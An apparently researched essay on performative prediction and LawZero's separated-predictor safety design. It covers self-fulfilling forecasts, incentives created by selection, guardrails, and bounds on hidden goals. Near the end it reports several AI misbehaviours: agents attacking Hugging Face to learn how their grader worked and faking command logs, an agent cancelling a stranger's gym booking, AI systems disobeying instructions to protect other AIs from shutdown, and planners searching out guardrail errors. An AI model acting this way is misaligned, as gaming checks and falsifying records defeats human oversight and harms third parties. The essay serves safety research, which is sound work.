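Forecasts about people can change the outcomes they predict. A forecast of an alloy's melting point can't change that temperature, though it can affect which measurements people record. But if a navigation app tells thousands of drivers that the ring road is clear, enough of them may take it to cause a jam. The app records the jam, developers train the next version on that data, and they may then judge the new version by how its own forecasts turn out.

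Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict. In their example, a bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the data that result when people act on a model with weights θ. The model's performative risk is its average loss on those data:

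PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)} [ ℓ(z; θ) ]

Since θ appears twice, the model can lower this number either by predicting the data better or by changing the data so that they are easier to predict.

According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), performative effects occur whenever a prediction concerns people. Sometimes the influence is the purpose, as when a doctor uses a forecast of illness to prevent it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes performative prediction as the search for models that work well on the data they bring about.

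### Three consistent forecasts of a bank run

A forecast is a fixed point if it is still right after its release. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example with three. A newspaper's AI publishes a probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The real probability of a run is then

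f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The last term is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so at each of these forecasts the actual chance of a run equals p. A forecast of 50% leads to a run 47.6% of the time, and a forecast of 70% leads to one 71.8% of the time.

Suppose the newspaper keeps retraining its model to match how often runs followed the previous forecast. If the forecast starts at 50%, it falls to 12% after ten rounds and settles at 10%. If it starts at 70%, it rises to 88% after ten rounds and settles at 90%. The average log loss is 0.33 at both end points, so selecting for accuracy doesn't favor the one where the bank is safer.

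Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives back the same model, and performatively optimal if it has the lowest average loss on the data it produces. In the bank example, the optimal forecast is about 97%, which leads to a run 94% of the time, so it is not a fixed point. Its average log loss is 0.25. Near a fixed point, the score loses little from a small exaggeration and gains more from the outcome becoming more certain. A newspaper that rewarded its AI for the score of its published forecasts would therefore reward it for causing runs and slightly overstating their probability.

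The same thing can happen when there is only one fixed point. In a coin example from Perdomo and colleagues, with suitable numbers, the probability of heads is 0.6 + 0.2p after a forecast of p. The only consistent forecast is 75%, which has an average squared error of 0.1875. After a forecast of 83%, heads comes up only about 77% of the time, yet the average squared error is lower, at 0.1833.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, setting aside forecasts of complete certainty. If there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, a specially designed scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as desired, but they show that this is impossible for more than two outcomes.

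### Which training methods reward influence?

A loss on a fixed dataset does not reward influence, because the model's predictions cannot change the records. Treutlein and Hudson make this point about training on historical data in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*.

Training a model on the outcomes of its own forecasts need not reward influence either. Suppose the newspaper publishes a forecast, observes whether a run follows, and uses gradient descent to move the model's forecast towards that result. The update treats the result as given, as if there were a stop-gradient between the forecast and its effect. The average adjustment is proportional to f(p) − p, which is zero at a fixed point. Treutlein and Hudson show that such training can settle at a fixed point, and that the one it reaches depends on where training starts and on the details of the method.

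Choosing between models by their results, by contrast, can reward influence. If the newspaper releases several models in separate cities and keeps the one with the lowest loss on what followed, it is comparing their performative risks, and any influence on the outcome counts towards the score. Treutlein and Hudson warn that a search over learning algorithms can also reward influence if it judges them by accumulated loss. Reinforcement learning can do the same if it makes forecasts more likely when they have scored well.

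| Method in the bank example | Forecast it leads to | Chance of a run | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from 50% | 10% | 10% | 0.33 |
| Retraining from 70% | 90% | 90% | 0.33 |
| Keeping whichever forecast scores best after release | 97% | 94% | 0.25 |

Retraining can end badly even when nothing rewards the predictor for influence. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges on the model with the highest performative risk. A good track record also doesn't rule out influence. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that influence outcomes while making forecasts that no efficient test could distinguish from the truth.

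### A small test of hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses simple tasks to test which training methods produce learners that reduce their loss by influencing what they predict. In the first task, the learner receives no inputs and predicts two random numbers at each step. Both numbers average zero and the loss is squared error, so the intended answer is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of the numbers, the other stops varying at the next step.

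Suppose both numbers have a variance of 1. A learner that predicts zero for both has an average loss of 2 per step. A learner that always predicts just over 0.5 for the first number increases its loss there by 0.25 but reduces its loss on the other by 1, for a total of about 1.25. The reduction always comes one step after the increase.

The baseline learner, trained with ordinary gradient descent, which responds only to the present error, passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and is a common way to tune settings such as the learning rate. At regular intervals, copies of the best-scoring 20% of learners, including their weights, replace the worst 20%, and every learner's settings are changed slightly at random. The score was still prediction error, measured at the last step of each interval, but large populations now often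 learned to predict more than 0.5.

The second task was a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more at the current step, but an agent that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the agents should have ignored the future and defected. Agents trained without population-based training did defect, but many trained with it cooperated, especially in large populations with short intervals between rounds of copying.

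Some agents cooperated even when copying happened after every step, so a longer horizon cannot fully explain the cooperation. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, which makes cooperation look profitable. The researchers tested this without a population, using Q-learning, which keeps an average score for each action. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time. This happened only with a particular first memory and starting state, but it shows that a method can reveal the incentive without choosing between models.

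The third experiment simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A network predicted which article a user would click. Showing users an article increased their interest in that type, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. Population-based training, which selected for accuracy, made the networks accurate sooner. It also made the mix of users change faster, and users' interests change faster and further. This extra change appeared only at accuracies above 60%, so only the more accurate networks exploited their influence on users. At low accuracy, selection caused less change than ordinary training.

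The researchers' remedy, context swapping, trains the learners in separate copies of the environment and moves each one to a different copy at every step. A learner that makes the next step easier therefore helps the next learner to arrive and gains no advantage over its competitors. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to near the baseline in the first two tasks, and no Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time. But in the smallest populations, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time when copying happened at every step.

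Context swapping did not work on the news site. With population-based training, it had little effect on how much the users changed, and without that training it slowed learning. The researchers suggest that the copies of the site had become different, so the best predictions for one were no longer the best for another.

This is early, small-scale evidence. The researchers made the first two tasks very simple so that a learner would find any incentive its training revealed. The results show that adding selection can change what a learner does while its performance measure stays the same, but they don't show how often a large network would find a subtler form of influence. Treutlein and Hudson cite the experiments as a warning about hyperparameter search and do not repeat them at a larger scale.

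### The Predict-O-Matic argument

"The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", a 2019 story by AI safety researcher Abram Demski, is about a general prediction machine whose answers people act on. The worry is that predictions which make themselves come true have low error, so training that keeps whatever had low error will accumulate them, even if nobody gives the machine a goal beyond accuracy.

John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, offered a prize for a good objection to the view that a prediction machine would not seek self-fulfilling prophecies by default. On this view, the machine would learn about itself as it learns about any other object, much as people learn about their own brains. It would not identify the forecaster in its world model as itself.

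One commenter argued that training selects for low error regardless of how the machine represents itself, so if its predictions affect the data used to score it, a version that finds fixed points will score better. The commenter agreed that this probably wouldn't happen if developers trained the machine only on data it could not affect and then froze it. Krueger and colleagues' results support this distinction between data the machine can and cannot affect. But they also suggest that training on affected data is not enough by itself to produce the behavior, since their gradient-descent learners passed the tests.

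Demski's example in that discussion does not depend on selection between versions. Someone often asks the machine what they will do next and tends to do what it predicts. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the more regular pattern, and its next predictions reinforce that pattern. Demski argued that the machine and the person together carry out an optimisation that neither performs alone. The newspaper and its readers do the same when repeated retraining moves the forecast from 70% to 90%.

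It is uncertain how far such a process could go. According to *Predicting perverse donors*, a purely predictive AI could prompt people to do things they would not otherwise have considered. Whether this happens depends on how self-confirming those strange outcomes are compared with ordinary ones, and on whether the AI could explore them well enough to find a prediction that comes true.

### How LawZero proposes to break the loop

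Bengio and colleagues treat a released prediction as an intervention, meaning a value that someone sets from outside. In the bank example, the Predictor would have to answer questions such as

Q(run | do(Q̃ = 0.9))

where Q̃ is the published forecast and "do" marks the intervention. If a reader merely came across a 90% forecast, it would be evidence that the bank was already in trouble. Setting the forecast to 90% says nothing about the bank's past and changes only what may happen next. The correct answers trace out the curve f, which has one value for each forecast, so the training target is unique even though there are three fixed points. The paper suggests that developers could teach the Predictor such effects by staging toy cases where a forecast changes an outcome and adding the results to the data.

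Consequence-invariant training sends no signal back through the released answer, so that these effects don't become a reward. Developers must also choose between checkpoints, the versions of a network saved during training, using only measures computed from the fixed dataset. Bengio and colleagues rule out choosing checkpoints by their error after deployment, which favours the 97% forecast.

The scaffold still has to decide which forecast to publish. It looks for a value q that satisfies

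q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃ = q))

and, if there is none, it can choose one that comes close. In the bank example, 10%, 60% and 90% all qualify. The scaffold must choose between them by explicit, audited rules, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted chance of a specified harm.

It can also publish nothing. The proposed guardrail withholds a forecast if publishing it would raise the log-odds of the harm by at least a set threshold, compared with publishing nothing. Suppose the chance of a run is 10% when the newspaper publishes nothing. Publishing 10% leaves that chance unchanged, publishing 60% raises the log-odds by 2.6, and publishing 90% raises them by 4.4. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail allows only the 10% forecast.

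This puts the choice between outcomes into code that people can read. But the code depends on the Predictor's estimate of the curve. If that estimate wrongly implied that readers would ignore a 90% forecast, the scaffold could publish the forecast and still pass an audit of its rules.

Bengio and colleagues add that the Predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to carry out a strategy over many answers. Krueger and colleagues' first task shows the limits of that protection. The learner had no inputs at all, but the environment carried the effect of each prediction to the next step.

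### The same team over many rounds

These rules apply within a training run, but the results of published forecasts can still enter the dataset for the next run. This doesn't in itself reward influence, because the next Predictor is trained to explain the new records and gets no credit for having caused them. The records should include every published forecast. Otherwise the next Predictor would learn how often banks fail without learning that the forecasts contributed to the failures.

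People also choose which version of a model to build on between training runs. A team that has deployed several versions will want to use the one that did best, and may keep its weights, training settings or way of phrasing questions. Suppose one version forecasts a 60% chance of a bank run and another forecasts 90%, in separate but similar cities. Both forecasts are honest fixed points, meaning that each is correct once people have reacted to it, and their expected log losses are 0.67 and 0.33. The team would keep the second version because it was more accurate, even though its forecasts caused more bank runs. This could happen even if every training run used a fixed dataset and a loss that ignored consequences.

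Selection can spread such a trait quickly. Suppose 1 of 100 versions starts with a habit of influencing what it predicts, the habit always puts a version among the top scorers, and the team follows the copying rule from population-based training. The number of versions with the habit doubles each round until it exceeds 20, then rises by 20 a round, so all 100 have it after nine rounds. Further training could weaken the habit between rounds, and noisy scores would slow its spread. A team that kept only the best version would adopt the habit in the first round.

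Scoring all the versions on the same outcomes removes some of this incentive. In Krueger and colleagues' first task, every version would benefit from the reduced randomness, but only the one that caused it would incur the extra 0.25. But a shared test favours the version the team has already deployed when its forecasts are self-fulfilling. If that version forecasts 90%, the chance of a run becomes 90%, and a rival that forecasts 10% has a log loss of 2.08 on the results. The rival's forecast would have been just as accurate as the deployed version's if the newspaper had published it instead.

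Accuracy can also mislead the team when forecasts don't affect the results. Suppose two versions propose experiments and forecast the correct probabilities for their results. One proposes experiments with two equally likely results and has an average log loss of 0.69. The other proposes experiments whose result is 95% certain and has an average loss of 0.20. The second looks better, although each of its experiments provides less than a third as much information. Krueger and colleagues describe a similar effect in recommendation, where a system can improve its accuracy by driving away users who are hard to predict.

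Judging versions by usefulness has a different flaw. A false forecast can produce better journeys than an accurate one, as with the bridge planner that relied on median trip times. The team would then select the version that made the false forecast, even though no gradient from the reward had trained it.

But selection by people is much weaker than training by gradient descent. Choosing the best of eight versions in each of ten rounds allows about a billion sequences of choices. As a rough guide, that could uncover a pattern that chance would produce once in a billion tries. To show how rare a coordinated plan might be, Bengio and colleagues describe a chatbot that harms 100 users, where the Predictor must misjudge 100 separate turns for each user. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 errors would be 10^−20,000, which no realistic amount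 of selection between versions could overcome.

They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that their theorem does not assume independence. One simple habit, such as understating the risks of whatever the team is working on, could cause thousands of errors at once, and selection could find it much more easily than thousands of independent errors. They reply that widespread errors tend to raise the training loss, and that the loss must give enough weight to questions about safety. Such a loss should expose a general habit of understating risk, but it may miss one confined to situations that the training questions rarely cover.

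The team can reduce the remaining incentive by sealing a random sample of forecasts until the results are in, and choosing between versions only on those, because a forecast that nobody has seen cannot cause its own success. Earlier published forecasts could still affect the results, so the sample should come from places where the version's other forecasts have had no influence. The experiments also need to be a random sample, or ones that every version forecasts, because a version that picks its own tests can pick easy ones. However, nobody can act on the sealed forecasts, and they don't show how well the published ones work.

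## What goal-directedness remains when training is kept apart?

Suppose the developers have closed all these routes. The model has its own weights and a loss that measures only accuracy, and nobody steered its data or chose between its versions by their effects on the world. Goals can still enter through the system the developers build around the model, or through a planner that searches out the model's mistakes. They could also form in the model's own weights, because much of the training data comes from people pursuing goals.

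### The assembled system is still an agent

Fornasiere and colleagues treat each of the three parts of agency (affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence) as a matter of degree. For example, a scale that can only display weights has far fewer affordances than a language model that can send emails and run code. A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three, so lowering any one should reduce the danger. A highly intelligent system with strong goals can't affect the world if it has no way to act, and a system with many ways to act has no reason to use them in any particular direction if it has no goals. LawZero wants its Predictor to score high only on intelligence.

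A scaffold adds back the other two, a goal and the means to act. On the drive home, the forecaster supplies the 30% chance of a lift, the selector the preference for short trips, and the car the means to act. Bengio and colleagues accept that a whole system may be agentic even if its Predictor is not. *AI Safety* places the agency in the scaffold, which receives the goal, makes a plan and proposes actions.

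Building such an agent takes little work. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a user who keeps asking the Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach some goal, then carries out the answers, perhaps without meaning to build an agent. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, Bengio described a more direct method. The scaffold queries the model for the probability that each possible action will achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and these probabilities amount to a policy. Bengio presented this as the next step in LawZero's research after the guardrail, since the world is demanding agents.

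For public use, Fornasiere and colleagues hope it may be enough to let users ask only about facts and to bar questions about how agents would behave. Bengio's question is allowed under both restrictions. "Would this patch stop the attack?" is a factual question about an action, and a short program could ask it of the Predictor for a thousand different patches. Only the separate filter for harmful queries could block it.

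### Why the selector is hard to leave out

A system with no selector would be bad at science. Suppose the ring road tends to jam on evenings when the bridge lifts. The lifts may push cars onto the ring road, or high tides may bring out both the beach traffic and the boats that the bridge lifts for. If the app has no record of the tides and both theories fit its data equally well, it will keep giving each a 50% probability, however many evenings it observes. Raising the bridge on randomly chosen evenings would show which theory is right, but somebody has to decide to do that.

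The criticism that causal knowledge needs action is strongest for questions that can't be answered without acting, which LawZero's system would leave open by design. Critics conclude that the system will always trail systems that explore, and that laboratories and armies will prefer AI that acts to AI that advises.

Bengio and colleagues reply that people or the scaffold can search and run experiments while the Predictor stays as it is. If a learned component chooses which databases to search or programs to run, they want to reward it only for reducing error on the question at hand, not for its effects in the world. This protects the Predictor, but it also means that a Scientist AI that does much science of its own will be an agent, and its safety will depend partly on the selector.

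### What separation still buys

Separate training helps by keeping the objective in a known place. Suppose the driver retires and now wants to watch boats. An engineer replaces "minus one for every minute" in the selector with "plus one for every lift". The forecast is still a 30% chance of a lift, so the bridge is now worth 0.3 and the ring road nothing. With MuZero, the same change would make the old value and policy outputs useless, and the network might never have learned to represent boats. If the engineer deleted the objective altogether, the app could still forecast lifts but would have no basis for choosing a route.

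A researcher who specialises in aligning model-based systems similarly argues that engineers can intervene on either the world model or the value function without changing the other. Each may consist of a trillion uninterpretable numbers, but engineers know where it is in memory, what it does and how training updates it.

Even when we can read a planner's goal, though, we can't tell from it which methods the planner will find. *AI Safety* recounts how an Australian asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by removing the person at the front of the queue, and then couldn't restore the booking. Nothing was wrong with the goal itself. A separate predictor could have shown that the action would take away a stranger's place, provided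 that someone had set up the scaffold to query it.

The benefit also shrinks if the scaffold uses an untrusted agentic model to plan, as LawZero allows. That model may have goals in its weights that nobody wrote down. Engineers can then read the rules for vetoing a plan, but not the objective that produced it.

### Searching for the model's mistakes

The more options a planner searches, the more likely it is to choose one that looks best only because the model overrates it. Suppose a navigation app has learned from many trips that the ring road takes 18 minutes. It can also consider back roads, all of which take 20 minutes. Its estimate for each back road has a random error with a standard deviation of two minutes. The estimates are too long as often as they are too short, so the model has no outcome bias.

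| Back roads considered | Chance that at least one looks faster than the ring road | Average estimate for the best-looking one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 20.0 minutes |
| 10 | 82% | 16.9 minutes |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 15.0 minutes |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 13.5 minutes |

The app makes the wrong choice about one time in six when it considers one back road, and almost always when it considers a hundred. As it considers more roads, its predicted travel time falls, but the actual trip still takes 20 minutes.

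An exact posterior would not have this problem. Suppose the app knew that back roads average 20 minutes and that their true times have a standard deviation of one minute. Most of the variation in its raw estimates would be error, so Bayes' rule would move a 15-minute estimate four-fifths of the way back to the average, to 19 minutes, and the app would stay on the ring road. The weakness therefore comes from the difference between the trained network and the posterior, which no realistic amount of computing power will remove entirely.

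Training on the planner's own data helps because the planner tests the estimates that would mislead its choices. Of the hundred back roads, about 16 look faster than the ring road. The app drives the most promising one, records 20 minutes, corrects the estimate and tries the next. After about 16 trips and half an hour of lost time, no back road wrongly looks faster than the ring road. An app that tried the back roads in random order would need about 95 trips to find all 16 errors. This assumes that one trip corrects one estimate. In a real network, correcting one road's estimate can improve the estimates for others or make them worse. The app chooses each trip using only the data already recorded, so its choices don't bias the posterior.

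LawZero's design gets this help slowly, because the dataset stays fixed during a training run and new results are used only in the next one. Until then, the planner can keep returning to the same mistakes. Learning from mistakes also doesn't help when a single one would be a disaster, as it would be for a guardrail against catastrophic harm.

Suppose a guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in a thousand, and its errors are independent. A planner that proposes a thousand harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and with five thousand the chance is over 99%. The guardrail's average error rate is a poor measure of its safety against a planner that can keep trying.

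Bengio raised this weakness with 80,000 Hours. If a separately trained policy is much smarter than the guardrail, it can find contexts and actions that the guardrail gets wrong, much as people find jailbreaks for chatbots. Part of Bengio's answer is that the Predictor should also estimate how reliable its own probability is, and reject any question on which it is unreliable. This covers the mistakes that the second estimate flags as possible. But that estimate also comes from a network, and a long search may find plans for which both the probability and the estimate are wrong.

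Capable agents do study the checks they expect to face. *AI Safety* describes OpenAI agents that took cybersecurity tests in 2026 and found a shortcut to the answers. They believed an automated grader would inspect their activity records, and they attacked the AI company Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, though it checked only whether the answer was right. They also developed ways to make a record show one command when they had run another, and about 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale. These agents did not plan with a separate world model, so the case is not evidence about noisy estimates, but it does show that an agent may spend effort on a check even when nobody has asked it to.

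Several measures make the search harder. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* requires a guardrail at least as capable as the AI it guards. Engineers can limit the number of proposals and treat repeated vetoes as a warning. *AI Safety* proposes monitors that watch through a one-way channel, so the planner would not get the feedback it needs to search against them. A planner could also stay close to actions in the data, as V-JEPA 2's does, but it would then miss good plans further away.

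### Goals inside the predictor

To forecast a chess master's next move, a model needs something like the master's ability to plan. This planning is harmless if it ends in a forecast of what the master will do. The worry is that a process inside the model might plan towards its own objective and choose the model's answers for their effects. AI safety researchers call such a process an inner optimiser, meaning a search that training builds inside a network, with an objective nobody specified.

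Human text is one possible source of such goals. Bengio told 80,000 Hours about a recent finding that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions in order to protect other AI systems from shutdown. Bengio finds this hard to explain as a by-product of training on rewards, since it doesn't obviously help the system do anything, whereas people do protect others like themselves. This is suggestive at best, because it is better evidence against reward training as the source than for human text. LawZero's remedy is to record text as reports of who said what, so that training gives no credit for imitating a wish.

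Even so, training might produce a predictor with a hidden goal by accident. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) uses Go to argue that this is very unlikely. If about one move in a hundred is good and a win takes about a hundred good moves, a random player wins with probability 10^−200. Bengio expects predictors that bend their answers towards a goal to be similarly rare among all possible predictors.

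MuZero also began with random weights. Training repeatedly compared its predictions with the results of games and searches, and this turned it into a Go player that random weights would practically never produce. The rarity of an outcome among random weights therefore protects the developers only if nothing in training favours that outcome.

### LawZero's bound

Bengio and colleagues put both halves of the argument into one inequality:

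P(training gives a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

A predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with giving no answers. The other two quantities, R and C, are defined by sorting all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band.

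The proof is short. Whatever band the trained predictor ends up in, its chance of being dangerous is at most C times the share of dangerous predictors among random weights in that band. That share is at most R, so the chance is at most C times R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The inequality holds at every step of training, so it also covers half-trained predictors. How useful the bound is depends on whether C and R are small, and Bengio and colleagues say neither can be computed directly in practice.

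They argue that R is small because harm on a large scale takes many coordinated errors. An appendix makes this more precise, with a bound on the share of dangerous predictors in a band after training:

exp( K + K₀ + ln N − dΨ )

Here d is the number of independent ways a predictor in the band can differ from the posterior, roughly the number of questions it can answer. Ψ measures how much rarity each of these dimensions adds. N counts the patterns of error that would cause the harm, K₀ allows for any tendency of random weights to produce them, and K covers whatever training adds to that tendency. They expect d to be astronomically large and the other terms to depend only on the much smaller number of errors the harm requires.

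In the simplest case, errors spread evenly in all directions. If 100 of 10,000 dimensions matter to the harm, those 100 will contain about 1% of the total squared error on average. If the harm requires them to contain 10%, the share of predictors with that pattern is below 10^−313, according to the paper's formula.

The result is very sensitive to the assumption of evenness. If harm-related errors typically made up 8% of the total, the same formula would allow about three predictors in a million, and at 10% or more it would give no protection. Their share could be this high if the loss barely penalised them, because predictors could then vary freely in the directions that matter. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Their loss must give weight to questions about safety, which should help, but only with harms the developers thought to ask about.

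Evenness also fails if a single cause produces thousands of matching errors, as an inner optimiser would by pursuing one objective. Bengio and colleagues reply that the source of the errors doesn't matter, since any predictor that makes them already counts as dangerous. This keeps the inequality true, but it doesn't show that R is small. The counting argument is less convincing for an inner optimiser's errors because they wouldn't arise independently.

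Researchers also cannot measure R among accurate networks, where it matters most. Random weights almost never predict well, so nobody can sample accurate random networks and count the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues suggest that red teams search for dangerous networks among trained predictors with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not confirm it.

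The case for a small C rests on consequence-invariant training, which gives predictors no credit for their effects in the world. Any enrichment would have to come from an accidental link between danger and something training does respond to, such as the size of a gradient. This premise is easier to test than the one about R. Researchers could compare predictors with similar losses and check whether their gradients or the curvature of the loss predict which ones behave dangerously on a stand-in task. A strong link would count against the design. The July 2026 paper proposes this check but reports no results.

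The bound also misses hazards that the dataset doesn't reveal, because the posterior determines what counts as dangerous. Small risks can add up as well. Suppose a harm has a one-in-a-million chance, and each answer that the guardrail allows raises its log-odds by 0.1. If these increases add together, a hundred answers would raise the chance to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore need to assume separately that even the ideal posterior, behind its guardrail, stays within the overall limit.

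The paper also has a simpler result that doesn't depend on the premise about C. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind its guardrail, the Predictor is too. This result covers only the end of training, and it still assumes that the posterior is safe behind its guardrail.

### How likely is a planner inside the model?

Bengio and colleagues expect a planner to be hard to hide. When the Predictor checks an answer against the reasons the Explainer proposes, a planner would have to either show up in those reasons or maintain a consistent set of errors, which the loss penalises. They concede that parts of a network's internal state may never be expressed in words, so the explanations can't rule out a hidden planner.

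Researchers who work on model-based reinforcement learning disagree about how worrying this is. The alignment specialist quoted earlier thinks the main danger is that the planner, value function and world model do their usual jobs and together produce a plan to do harm. A world model that contains a hidden planning agent seems to this specialist quite unlikely in such systems and possible to guard against, though much depends on the details of the system.

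Another participant in the discussion agreed that some versions of the problem are improbable but distrusted the labels given to a system's parts. They thought the networks that choose and score actions probably learn world models and planning skills of their own, and that information about values and plans may leak into the part labelled "world model" unless the engineers prevent it. It is safer to judge each part by how it was built and trained than by its label.

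The evidence on MuZero and Dreamer supports this second view of existing systems, because reward influences what their models learn, and MuZero's model also contains a policy. The view is a weaker objection to a fully separated design, which removes the known ways the selector's goals reach the model. The only goal-directedness left would be the planning a model learns by predicting people who plan. Whether the model would ever start planning toward goals of its own is an empirical question, and nobody has yet trained the kind of predictor that could answer it.

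Bengio and colleagues suggest a cheaper experiment, fine-tuning an existing language model with their objective and contextualised data to see whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately. The model would start with whatever drives it had picked up from human text, so if those drives survived the new training, that would be only weak evidence against a Predictor trained from scratch. Their disappearance would be some evidence that the training can remove goals as well as avoid adding them.
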